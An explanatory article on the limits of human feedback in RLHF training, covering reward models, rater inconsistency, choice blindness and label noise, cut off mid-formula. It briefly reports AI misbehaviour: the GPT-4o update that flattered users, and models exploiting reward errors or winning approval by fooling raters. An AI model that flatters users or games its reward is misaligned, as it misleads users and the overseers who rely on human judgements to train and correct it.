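# The limits of human feedback for training AI models

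## How human judgements become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training AI models on human judgements of their outputs. Raters (also called annotators, labellers, evaluators or crowdworkers) compare outputs and pick the better ones. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict those picks, and then train the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

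The method exists because much of what people want from a chatbot is easy to recognise but hard to write down. Nobody has a formula for a tactful reply, but most people can say which of two replies is more tactful, and those comparisons are enough to train on. Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised the modern version with *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), in which people chose between short clips of simulated robots and Atari games. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. The release of ChatGPT then made the technique famous. Flaws in the judgements can pass into the reward model, and from there into the model that people use.

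### From the rater's screen to the changed model

A language model trained only on web text tends to continue a question instead of answering it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a model that is given a question about the capital of France and continues with the same question about Germany and Italy. Developers therefore first fine-tune the model on prompts paired with good answers (about 13,000 prompts for InstructGPT). RLHF starts from this fine-tuned model and has three steps: collect human judgements, fit a reward model to them, and train the language model against the reward model.

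Lambert also compares two chatbot answers to a user who writes that they have to give a presentation tomorrow and are panicking. In answer A, the chatbot warmly tells the user that the stress is normal and suggests doing one practice run, then resting. In answer B, it bluntly tells them to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking it.

A rater reads a user's message and two answers, then picks the one they prefer. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used a screening test to choose about 40 contractors for this work. To save time, they ranked four to nine answers at once, since a ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36. They had to guess what the user wanted, and Ouyang and colleagues concede that the guess could be wrong. Only the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one go on to the next step, without the rater's reasons for the choice.

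Now the reward model. Developers usually build it out of a language model, swapping the part that predicts the next word for a part that outputs a single number, the score r. To get from picks to scores they need some assumption about how the two relate, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A and B have equal scores, the formula gives A a 50% chance of being preferred. If A's score is 1 point higher, the chance is about 73%, and if it is 2 points higher, about 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every answer's score would not change these probabilities. Chess ratings work in much the same way, since the difference between two players' Elo points gives an estimate of how likely one is to beat the other.

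Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to assign high probability to the raters' choices. For each pair, training minimises the loss −log P(preferred answer wins). Suppose a rater preferred A to B, but the untrained reward model gives A a score of 0.2 and B a score of 0.5. The probability of the rater's choice is then 43%, and the loss is 0.85. Training raises A's score and lowers B's. Once A scores 1.1 and B scores −0.4, the probability is 82% and the loss is 0.20. The size of each adjustment is proportional to 1 − P, so a pair that the model already ranks correctly with confidence barely changes it. InstructGPT's reward model was trained this way on rankings for 33,000 prompts. It predicted the choices of the raters it had trained on 72.4% of the time and those of other raters 69.6% of the time, close to the rate of about 73% at which the raters agreed with each other.

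In the last step the chatbot gets new prompts, 31,000 of them in InstructGPT's case, with no human labels at all. It generates an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the chatbot's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. There is a brake on this. Developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

reward = r(answer) − β × log(new probability of the answer / old probability)

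If the chatbot has become ten times as likely to produce some answer, the natural logarithm of that ratio is 2.3, and with an illustrative β of 0.1 the answer loses 0.23 points. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) report in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that without such a penalty, language models often drift into nonsense text that happens to score well.

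After this training, the chatbot is more likely to give the warm answer to the next person who panics about a presentation. It may well do the same for someone who has lost a job or failed an exam, although no rater looked at answers for those situations. Developers use a reward model because it can apply a limited number of human judgements to an unlimited number of outputs, but its scores for outputs that no rater has seen are guesses. Developers often repeat the process several times, collecting new comparisons of the changed model's answers. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons, but it still needs people to make them.

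Training on human judgements works, at least by the raters' standards. They preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT to those of the equally large GPT-3 85% of the time, and they even preferred those of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of a GPT-3 with 175 billion. One can object that human approval was both the training signal and the test. Casper and colleagues argue that when reward models are evaluated this way, the test will tend to fail where the training does. But InstructGPT also improved on a more factual measure. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the source text, it made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3.

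### What the formula takes for granted

Lambert calls the Bradley-Terry model a useful approximation that often works well. It carries three assumptions, and real raters break all of them.

The Bradley-Terry model gives each output a single hidden score, which has to combine tact, accuracy, length and every other quality that affects the judgement. Differences between scores add up, so if A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A must beat C 88% of the time. The model also rules out cycles in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. Casper and colleagues doubt that people's values fit this structure, since preferences depend on context and change over time.

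It also assumes that all raters are alike, since r(A) doesn't depend on who is judging. Say 100 people judge the presentation answers and 73 pick the warm one, A. The best-fitting gap between the two answers' scores is almost exactly 1. The gap would be the same whether everybody mildly preferred A and sometimes wavered, or 73 people loved A and 27 firmly disliked it, so nobody can tell from the scores alone which was the case.

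Finally, the formula assumes that errors depend only on the gap. A rater should make mistakes as often on a pair of mathematical proofs as on a pair of poems if the gaps are equal, and almost never when the gap is wide (at a gap of 5, the formula has the rater choose correctly 99.3% of the time). But people do misclick on easy pairs, so *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* assumes a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. With that change, a gap of 2 gives 84% instead of 88%, and no gap gives more than 95%. This accounts for carelessness but not for a rater who is swayed by a confident tone, because that mistake always favours the more confident answer.

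Casper and colleagues give a more faithful description of the process, with more parts than the usual model. In their description, each judgement comes from a particular person in a varied population, in a particular context, and that person judges only what they can see of the output, which may not be all of it. They offer the description mainly as a list of what the usual model leaves out, for others to work on.

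### Other ways to ask

Choosing between two answers takes little effort, which helps explain why it is the most common form of feedback. But the choice doesn't show whether the rater found one answer slightly better or the other appalling. Casper and colleagues give an example of the harm this can do, in which raters always value a plain kind of answer at 1. They value a subtle kind at 10 when they see its point, which happens 40% of the time, and at 0 otherwise. The subtle answers average 4 but lose 60% of the comparisons, so training will favour the plain ones.

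A numerical rating would have recorded that. InstructGPT's raters scored overall quality from 1 to 7 when they evaluated the finished models. But rating answers takes more thought than picking the better one, one person's 5 may be another's 6, and the order of the answers can affect the scores. Some researchers have tried having raters mark on a slider how much better one option is, which shows the strength of a preference but requires a more complicated statistical model for each rater.

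Labels are also quick to give. OpenAI asked raters eleven yes-or-no questions about each answer, such as whether it gave harmful advice or expressed a moral judgement. The weakness of this method is that raters can't report a fault that isn't on the list. Some questions are also impossible to answer. OpenAI at first asked whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how somebody would later use the text.

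A rater can also correct an answer, such as by making the blunt reply kinder, and the reward model can then learn to prefer the new version to the old. This takes much more work, and the correction is only as good as the rater's writing. Written comments convey the most information. "Good advice, but don't tell a panicking person to stop overthinking" separates the content from the tone, which choosing between answers or giving a numerical rating doesn't do. But it is hard to turn such a comment into a score. In 2023, Casper and colleagues knew of no case where developers of large language models had fitted a reward model to comments with the techniques they surveyed.

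Users can also rate a chatbot's reply with a thumbs up or thumbs down, which takes them a second and costs the developer almost nothing. This has an advantage over a hired rater's choice because the user knows what they wanted. In a May 2025 post about a faulty ChatGPT update, OpenAI said the signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But the rating doesn't show what went wrong, and the user hasn't seen a second reply to compare with the first.

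Casper and colleagues consider this trade-off inescapable: richer feedback takes more effort, and budgets are finite.

### Wrong, conflicting, or hard to give

Return to the rater who preferred the warm answer. There are three quite different ways in which a judgement like that can cause trouble.

A rater's judgement can be wrong. Platforms often pay raters by the item, so a rater in a hurry may skim both answers and choose one they would have rejected on a second reading. Raters can also disagree without either being mistaken, as when one prefers a warm answer and another finds it padded and prefers a blunt one. Some judgements are hard to make at all. A rater may have to compare two long computer programs, one of which has a security hole, or two reports from an AI agent about work the rater never saw.

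Accidental clicks, differences in taste and missed security holes all look the same in the dataset, with one answer preferred and one rejected, and the standard fitting method treats them all as noise. However, they need different remedies. Adding raters will average out accidental clicks, but it won't settle differences in taste or help when none of the raters can spot the security hole.

Casper and colleagues call a problem with RLHF tractable if better practice could deal with it within RLHF, and fundamental if overcoming it would take a method that is no longer RLHF. They list 23 problems, 13 tractable and 10 fundamental. Ten of the 23 concern the feedback itself, and six of these are tractable. Five concern the reward model, but the only tractable one is that testing a reward model is difficult and expensive.

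The survey classes careless mistakes as tractable because better working conditions and quality checks reduce them, though it describes this as a marginal call. Raters who have harmful biases or sabotage the data on purpose are also a tractable problem, since developers can select people more carefully. Judging very difficult work is a fundamental problem, because better hiring can't remove the limits of human ability. The fact that people can be fooled is also fundamental, because RLHF rewards whatever wins approval, whether or not it deserves to. Conflict between judgements is fundamental too, because no single reward function can represent a diverse society. The survey calls this trivially true, and a limit on AI alignment in general more than on RLHF. Wrong judgements are therefore mostly a tractable problem, conflicting ones are a fundamental problem, and judgements that are hard to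 give involve both kinds.

The survey's least convincing classification is that of partial observability, where a rater sees only part of what the AI system did. The survey calls this problem tractable because developers can show raters everything the model saw, although presenting it in a form people can follow may be a challenge. That reasoning is fair for a chatbot's answer, but an agent that has worked for hours leaves a log that hardly anyone will read to the end. The survey notes that limited time and attention can have the same effect as missing information, and the tractable problem then becomes the fundamental one. The labels also don't show how serious a problem is, since a fundamental problem may be minor in practice and a tractable one may stay unfixed for years because the fix costs money.

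### Where human judgements enter training now

In early 2023, RLHF made up nearly all of post-training, the term developers use for everything done to a model after its initial training on text. It is now one part of it. The main addition is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the output, for example whether a mathematical answer is correct. Lambert describes this shift in the September 2026 edition. Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, used about a million preference pairs and only about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, relied on checkable problems for its main reinforcement learning stage. Reward models for general preferences were added at the end, alongside more checkable problems, to refine the result. Reinforcement learning has since taken a growing share of the computing power used to train leading models.

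Developers still train models on human preferences because most requests have no reference answer to check against. When OpenAI sorted customers' InstructGPT prompts, about 57% asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% were classification or question answering. Those figures are old, and users now ask for much more code, but no program can check, for example, whether a reply calmed someone down before a presentation.

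Developers' own documents partly support this. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data from reinforcement learning among the texts in the training corpus. The model's system card, the safety and capability document released with it in July 2026, includes a section on crowd workers under the heading of model training. However, AI graders now produce a lot of preference data, so not all of it records human judgements. Lambert notes that the makers of the most complex models have not released full details of their training, so the human share is unknown.

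OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an April 2025 post about a model that had begun to flatter people, describes a process that starts from written principles and then uses signals such as users' thumbs up and thumbs down to teach the model how to apply them. The update at fault had added these ratings as an extra reward signal. In a passage quoted on the blog of software developer Willison (2025), OpenAI says it believes that this and the update's other changes together weakened its primary reward signal.

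People judge the model once more before release. OpenAI tries a promising candidate on a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between side-by-side answers, and how they use the model. Staff also talk to it, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks", to catch problems that automated tests and user trials might miss.

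## Raters who are inattentive, inconsistent or have no settled view

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that a rater has a score in mind for every answer and reports it with some error. That is sometimes roughly true, but a rater might not read the answer, might have no opinion of it, or might make one up because the task requires one.

PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people scored chatbot answers, has examples of each. In one case the chatbot only repeated the user's words, and the same rater scored the answer 1 out of 100 on one occasion and 47 on another. The answer was an obvious failure, so the 47 looks like a slip of attention. Another rater saw a user's "Hello" and the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and scored the exchange 10, 50 and 100. It is hard to think of a view about greetings that would produce those scores, so the rater more likely had no view and scored at random.

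In a less clear-cut example, a user asked whether Kanye West was a good role model, and the chatbot declined to take a side. One rater scored this reply twice, giving it 87 one time and 54 the other. The reply seems balanced to someone thinking about fairness and evasive to someone who wants an answer, so the rater may have judged it each time by whichever thought came first. A settled preference wouldn't change with the rater's mood. Someone who can't stand padding, for example, will pick the blunt answer for the panicking presenter on different days and whichever side of the screen it is on.

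Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) collected the PRISM examples in *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML. They argue that researchers have put great effort into combining people's preferences but have done very little to check whether raters' responses are preferences at all.

### What survey researchers already knew

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse compared the answers that the same people gave to the same political questions at different times. On several issues the correlation was so low that many of them might as well have answered at random. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. As Ghafouri and colleagues recount, people give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and survey results can change dramatically when "I don't know" is an option. Raters who must choose between A and B usually don't have that option.

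In a 1995 article on the construction of preference, the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people often have reasons for their answers, but they form the preference when asked, from whatever seems relevant at that moment. In experiments he ran with Sarah Lichtenstein, people chose one option over another and then put a higher number on the one they had rejected. In RLHF, a comparison and a numerical rating from the same person could therefore train the model in opposite directions.

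People may also not know what influenced their choices. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes a classic experiment in which Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. Participants preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. They explained their choices by citing differences that didn't exist, and none of them mentioned position.

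Raters who choose at random affect a reward model differently from raters who construct a preference on the spot. Suppose that half of the raters have a view on two answers and 80% of those prefer A, while the other half choose at random. A then wins 65% of the comparisons instead of 80%, and the fitted gap between the scores shrinks from 1.39 to 0.62. The reward model favours A less strongly than it should, but still ranks it first. This is label noise, which averages out with more raters. But if an irrelevant cue sways most raters, as position did in the stockings study, more judgements only reinforce the wrong ranking.

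If a rater picks A in 75% of contexts, the Bradley-Terry model treats this as a weak preference for A, and developers can train on it. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this is often the right interpretation, but they worry that the model does not distinguish a weak preference from one that depends on the wording or the order of the answers.

### Scoring the same thing twice

To measure how often people contradict themselves, Ghafouri and colleagues needed data in which one person had judged the same thing more than once. Most RLHF datasets have hardly any, but *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) has some because its raters held several conversations each. After every message, they placed the chatbot's answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", without seeing the underlying number. By design, the dataset covers controversial and value-laden topics, where people may be less sure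 of their views than they are about a recipe.

For the other dataset, *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people in the United States score 150 requests to a chatbot from 0 to 100 for how harmful a helpful answer would be. The researchers chose mostly borderline requests, again to bring out disagreement.

Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then looked for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had scored. On a scale where 1 means identical, the required similarity was 0.9 for PRISM and 0.7 for PluriHarms, which has no exact repeats. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores were at least 15 points apart, which is about one standard deviation of the shifts within a single rater's scores.

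By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM were inconsistent (19.9%), and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%). Both figures need some care.

The 673 PluriHarms pairs come from only seven pairs of requests, each scored by up to 100 people, and in four of the seven one request is worse than the other. For example, one asks how a school records grades and the other asks what personal details it keeps about its pupils. Raters gave these average scores of 28 and 51, which seems sensible, yet such gaps count towards the 35.7%. The three pairs that ask for the same thing in different words are a better test. In those, 29% of the scores differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One person gave 100 to one version of a request for help in sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to the other. Even this test depends on one researcher's judgement of which pairs were equivalent. The two reactor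 requests had average scores of 80 and 65, so either the wording pushed many people in the same direction or the requests weren't quite equivalent.

The PRISM figure of 19.9% is less reliable. In an appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues apply the same similarity threshold to a wider pool of 43,933 pairs and find 54.9% of them inconsistent. They don't explain why the pools differ so much in size or result. I would take the 19.9% as proof that people contradict themselves, but not as an estimate of how often they do.

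They then examined 44 cases in PRISM where the same person gave scores at least 15 points apart to the same answer, from the same chatbot, to the same prompt. They attributed 25 of these (57%) to the absence of any view, 14 to views formed on the spot and 4 to confusion or carelessness. The remaining case was a real but unsettled opinion about whether a chatbot should agree with a political statement. The 57% does not apply to ratings in general, because the sample excludes repeats on which people agreed with themselves.

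The sorting also depended on interpretation. If the researchers couldn't think of a reason to prefer one greeting to another, they classified an inconsistent score for a greeting as a non-attitude. All 18 cases with greetings, thanks and the like ended up in that category, which is plausible but close to true by definition. Some of the repeats may also not be separate occasions. As Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *PRISM-X*, PRISM raters saw two answers from the same chatbot side by side after the first turn of a conversation. If the two answers were identical, a rater may have moved the sliders apart because they thought they were expected to score them differently.

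### Do inconsistent raters change the verdict?

Contradictions would matter little if they vanished in the average. Ghafouri and colleagues tested this on PluriHarms by sorting the requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and computing a ratio for each rater and theme:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance in random groups of the same rater's scores

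A ratio near 1 means that a person's scores vary as much within a theme as across random requests, while a low ratio means that they score requests within the theme similarly. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. If the less consistent raters are making errors, those errors therefore make the average more permissive instead of cancelling out.

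The researchers then simulated a small labelling project. They repeatedly drew five raters for each request and called the request harmful if most of the five scored it above 50. They report in the abstract that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict for 18.6% of requests. In the appendix, however, using only the consistent half of the raters flipped 17 of the 150 verdicts, or 11.3%, and using only the inconsistent half flipped 11. The 18.6% figure seems to be the sum of the two, 28 of 150, so 11.3% is the better estimate of the effect of removing inconsistent raters.

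It is also doubtful that the ratio measures inconsistency. Li and colleagues built their requests to range from harmless to dangerous, so a careful rater's scores can vary widely within a theme. Such a rater might give 10 to a question about how background checks for gun buyers work and 90 to one about buying untraceable guns. Somebody who gives 80 to anything that mentions guns gets a lower ratio and counts as more consistent. Some of the "inconsistent" raters may therefore have been paying closer attention, and removing them would replace a lenient verdict with a strict one without making it more accurate. There are no known correct scores for these requests to check either verdict against. Ghafouri and colleagues themselves leave open whether filtering raters in this way would improve a reward model.

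### Defending a choice one didn't make

Wu had 50 people from the Prolific platform each compare 20 pairs of chatbot answers and explain some of their choices on a separate page. Four times per person, that page secretly showed the answer they had rejected, labelled as the one they had selected. The raters did not object to 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people never objected. Psychologists call this choice blindness. In the original experiment, which used photographs of faces, the figure was 87%.

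One participant picked an answer that linked Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. The next page showed the other answer, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it for its "specific and accurate information".

The participants who didn't object to a swap may still have had a preference. In ordinary labelling, the rater's first choice goes into the dataset unaltered, and failing to notice a later swap doesn't make that choice wrong. The participants also saw only one answer on the second page, with no A or B beside it, and had little reason to suspect a trick. Nine people noticed the manipulation without objecting to any swap, and described it in a questionnaire at the end.

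Many of the explanations suggest that people had real preferences. In 34.5% of the swaps, people gave reasons that matched the answer they had originally chosen, although the other one was on the screen. In 21% their reasons matched the swapped answer, and in 35.5% they were too vague to tell. AI models sorted the reasons, and Wu's team checked the sorting by hand. Wu lists a direct test as future work, which would give people the same pair again a week later and see whether they chose the same answer.

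The experiment shows that a written explanation is a poor check on a choice. A developer who asks raters for their reasons to keep them honest may get a fluent defence of an answer the rater had rejected. A more worrying result for the labels is that participants agreed with the existing ones for these pairs only 56.1% of the time, when tossing a coin would give about 50%. This compares different people, so it can't separate unsettled views from conflicting ones, but many of the pairs must have been close calls. In a separate experiment with deliberately corrupted labels, Wu found that errors on close calls do the most damage to a reward model.

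### Pay, haste and chatbots

Some of the carelessness comes from paying raters per comparison. A rater who gets 50 cents per comparison earns $15 an hour by spending two minutes on each and $60 an hour by spending 30 seconds. The developer can't tell from a single click how long the rater thought about it. Tight deadlines also push raters who are paid by the hour to rush. Rushed raters rely on what they can judge at a glance, such as the length of an answer or its opening line.

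Fatigue adds to this. The PluriHarms raters answered 60 questions about themselves and then scored all 150 requests in a median time of 65 minutes, which leaves at most 26 seconds per request. Li and colleagues shuffled the requests for each person, which stops tiredness from always affecting the same ones but doesn't prevent the mistakes. The conditions were also fairly easy, with requests of only a sentence or two and pay of $15 an hour. In PRISM, the chatbots had instructions to keep their answers under 50 words, partly to spare the raters. Somebody comparing two long computer programs will tire sooner. None of these studies varied the pay or the pace to measure how much quality is lost. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend pay that doesn't penalize slow work, but they didn't test it.

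A rater can also hand the task to a chatbot. In June 2023, for *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk $1 to summarise the abstract of a medical paper. They trained a detector on summaries by ChatGPT and older ones by people, then ran it on the 46 summaries they received. It flagged 21 (46%) as machine-written, or 15 (33%) when they counted only those it was nearly certain about. Keystroke records showed that five people had typed their whole summary without pasting anything, and the detector correctly classified all five as human. Because the sample was so small, the margin of error on the 33% figure runs from 20% to 45%.

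A later study of the same kind, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), put chatbot use at about 30% when workers had no instructions about it. Asking them not to use chatbots and making it harder, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut this by about half. But summaries from workers who were asked not to use chatbots contained fewer of the essential keywords, so a ban can also lower the quality of the work.

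Both studies date from 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old, and both concern writing. Raters who only choose between two answers have less reason to use a chatbot, because clicking at random is even quicker than pasting the answers into one. The temptation is greater when raters have to write comments or corrections, or when the comparison is hard. If raters do use a chatbot, the client could have asked it directly, probably for less money, as Veselovsky and colleagues point out, and would then have known that the judgements came from a chatbot.

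### Is it all just inattention?

Ghafouri and colleagues say that contradictions persist among raters who pass attention checks and score clear cases sensibly, and that these contradictions depend on the wording and the kind of content. This is their reply to the objection that their raters weren't paying attention, in which case better pay and stricter screening would fix most of the problem.

The PluriHarms data partly support them. Li and colleagues hid three instructions among the requests, each telling raters to set the slider within a certain range, and excluded the 8 of 108 people who missed any of them. The remaining 100 rated clearly harmful requests 92 on average and clearly harmless ones 7, so they weren't clicking at random.

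Three attention checks can easily miss a rater who is sometimes distracted. If a rater's mind wanders on one request in ten, and they fail any check they meet while it does, they will still pass all three 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Passing suggests that the rater was paying attention for most of the session, but it is weak evidence that they gave any one score carefully.

The better evidence is that contradictions are concentrated in certain pairs of questions or requests. On two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs, only 5% of people gave scores more than 30 points apart. The figure was 24% for the reactor requests and 22% for two questions about finding weaknesses in software. The same people scored all of these in random order, so random lapses should have affected the three pairs more equally. But people may also skim more when a text is technical, as with a request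 about boron levels in a reactor. Inattention may therefore explain some of the contradictions, but I doubt that it explains all of them.

When a rater gives the greeting "Hi there!" a 10, it is almost impossible to tell whether they were careless or had no opinion. The rating is equally uninformative for the reward model in both cases, but the remedies differ. Developers can make raters more attentive with better pay and shorter shifts, though higher pay won't give them an opinion about a greeting. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest leaving such content out or asking only whether the answer is acceptable. They would also let raters say that they are unsure.

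Repeated items catch some of what attention checks miss. Ghafouri and colleagues propose repeating 5 to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 others in between so that people don't remember their first answer. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is enough to expose the least consistent raters. Someone who chooses by tossing a coin has about a 2% chance of matching their earlier choices on 15 or more of 20 comparisons.

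A rater who judges the same item differently the second time may have slipped, had no view, weighed things differently or changed their mind, and the mismatch doesn't show which. Rewording the item can show whether the phrasing made the difference. Swapping the two answers will catch a rater who always clicks on the left, whom an exact repeat would score as perfectly consistent. None of these checks will catch a rater who has a private idea of what "helpful" means, or one who always prefers the longer answer, because both are consistent in their judgments.

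## What wrong labels do to a reward model

Some wrong labels will get past any set of checks. If the errors are random, their effect on a reward model is easy to calculate and milder than one might expect.

Suppose that a share p of careful raters would prefer answer A to answer B, but misclicks and boredom reverse a share e of all labels. A then wins a recorded comparison either because the rater preferred A and the label survived, or because the rater preferred B and the label flipped:

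observed rate = (1 − e) × p + e × (1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e) × p

If answer A's true score is 2 points higher than answer B's, A should win 88% of comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model. With one label in five reversed, A wins only 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.88, or about 73%. That win rate corresponds to a gap of about 1 point, so the reward model learns only about half of the true gap.

A still comes first as long as e is below one half. Any true rate above 50% then stays above 50%, so a reward model with enough labels will rank the two answers correctly. If e is exactly one half, every pair looks like a coin toss, and if e is higher, the ranking is reversed.

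Flips also shrink large gaps more than small ones. With e at 20%, no answer can win more than 80% of its comparisons, which corresponds to a gap of 1.4. A true gap of 0.5 shrinks to 0.3, and a gap of 5 shrinks to just under 1.4. This matters in the last step of RLHF, where the reward is weighed against the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The developer could make up for every gap shrinking by half by halving β, but no choice of β undoes uneven shrinkage. If clumsy wording should cost an answer 2 points and dangerous medical advice should cost it 5, the reward model will subtract about 1 and 1.4 instead.

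### When more raters help

Suppose three raters judge the same pair, each is right 75% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right 42% of the time and exactly two are right another 42%, so the majority is right about 84% of the time. With five raters, this rises to 90%.

Having three people label each pair isn't always the best use of money. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, calculate that training with their method on labels flipped at rate e takes roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many pairs as training on clean labels. If single raters are wrong 25% of the time, that is 4 times as many pairs. Using the majority label from three raters reduces this to 2.1 times, but each pair then needs three labels, which makes 6.3 labels for every clean one. By this count, a developer with plenty of unlabelled pairs should label more of them once instead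 of labelling the same ones repeatedly. Repeated labels do, however, show which raters tend to disagree with the rest.

None of this works when raters share an error. Suppose that in a quarter of the pairs the worse answer sounds so confident that every rater picks it, and that every rater gets the other pairs right. Each rater is again right 75% of the time, but so is the majority, however many raters there are. Voting can even make things worse. If each rater has an independent 40% chance of getting a hard pair right, a majority of three gets it right only 35% of the time, and a larger panel does worse still. For such pairs e is above one half, even if the error rate for the whole dataset is low.

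### Reversing labels on purpose

Wu tested how many wrong labels a reward model can tolerate. Starting with the 160,800 training pairs in a public Anthropic dataset of conversations, Wu reversed 0, 10, 20, 30 or 50% of the labels at random. Wu then trained two kinds of reward model on these pairs, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma (2 billion), and tested both on 8,552 other pairs with their original labels.

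Accuracy here means the share of test pairs in which the reward model gives the preferred answer the higher score. For DeBERTa, it fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels reversed, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. At 50%, where the labels carry no information, it fell by 17.4 points, to the level of guessing. The margin, the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers, shrank much sooner. According to a curve that Wu fitted to the results, it halved with 16.3% of the labels reversed for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma.

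This is broadly what the flip formula predicts, since random flips shrink the gaps without changing the order. But the figure for Gemma is uncertain, though it is given to a decimal place. Wu tested no flip rates between 30% and 50%, and a reward model that matched the observed win rates perfectly would lose half its margin at a flip rate of 25% or lower. Wu also estimates that 10 to 15% of the dataset's labels were wrong before any were flipped. If so, about a quarter of DeBERTa's labels were wrong by the time its margin had halved.

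With 10% of the labels reversed, DeBERTa's accuracy stayed steady, but it disagreed with the version trained on the original labels for about 11% of the test pairs. It must have got some pairs wrong that the other version got right, and got nearly as many right that the other version got wrong. Statistical tests detected the corruption even at this level, but they require a developer to train several models or to have one trained on clean labels for comparison.

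Real errors are unlikely to be spread evenly, since people find close calls harder. Wu therefore also reversed 30% of the labels, choosing either the clear pairs, which had the widest margins, or the close calls, which had the narrowest. Reversing the close calls nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the clear pairs left it largely intact. DeBERTa disagreed with the clean version on 40% of the test pairs after the close calls were reversed, compared with 23% after the clear pairs were reversed. Wu's explanation is that close calls supply most of the learning signal, because a reward model barely adjusts to a pair it already ranks with confidence. That can't be the whole explanation, since a clear pair with a reversed label contradicts the model's ranking and should cause a large adjustment.

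To test whether the damage would reach users, Wu had a chatbot write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. Each reward model picked the best of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64 answers, and the clean reward model scored the picks. When the clean model did the picking, choosing from 64 answers raised the score by 0.335. The gain shrank as corruption increased, and was almost zero at 50%. But every reward model gave its own picks higher scores as the number of candidates grew. This was inevitable, because the highest of 64 scores is on average higher than the highest of 32, but a developer could take the rising scores as evidence that the selection was working.

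The clean reward model was one of the models being compared in this test, and it was also used to judge the answers, which no person read. Wu also did not train the chatbot on the corrupted rewards. Training would give the chatbot many more opportunities to exploit errors in the rewards, and Wu expects full training to do more harm than this test showed.

Researchers disagree about how robust RLHF is to noise, partly because they measure different things. Wu cites a study in which reward models withstood random flips of up to 30 or 40% of labels. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) cites one in which a 10% increase in flips reduced the trained model's win rate by 30%. The win rate is how often a model's answers beat those of a reference model, and it can fall sharply even when the reward model's accuracy looks fine.

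### Working out who is reliable

A majority vote gives a careful rater's label the same weight as a careless rater's. In 1979, the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method for estimating each person's error rates without knowing the right answers. Identifying the good raters requires the right answers and vice versa, so the method starts with a guess at one and uses it to improve the other.

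A developer can start by treating the majority's choice for each pair as the provisional answer. The developer then compares each rater's labels with these answers and tabulates the rater's habits, such as calling a tie in 30% of the cases where A is better. Next, the developer works out the answers again, giving reliable raters more weight, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

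Suppose a rater who is right 90% of the time prefers A, and two raters who are each right 60% of the time prefer B. If A and B were equally likely to be better beforehand, the odds that A is better are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)², or 4 to 1, so the more reliable rater's label outweighs the other two.

The method assumes that each pair has one true answer and that, given this answer, raters make mistakes independently. If confident prose misleads nine out of ten raters, the method will treat their choice as the truth and rate the tenth as less reliable for disagreeing. It will also rate people with unusual taste as less reliable.

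Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply this idea to chatbot training. Their method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization, first estimates the raters' reliability and the most likely answer for each pair, and drops the pairs that come out as ties. It then gives each remaining pair a weight that depends on how far the raters agree, with reliable raters counting for more:

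agreement s = 1 − H
weight = ½ × (tanh(s/λ) + 1)

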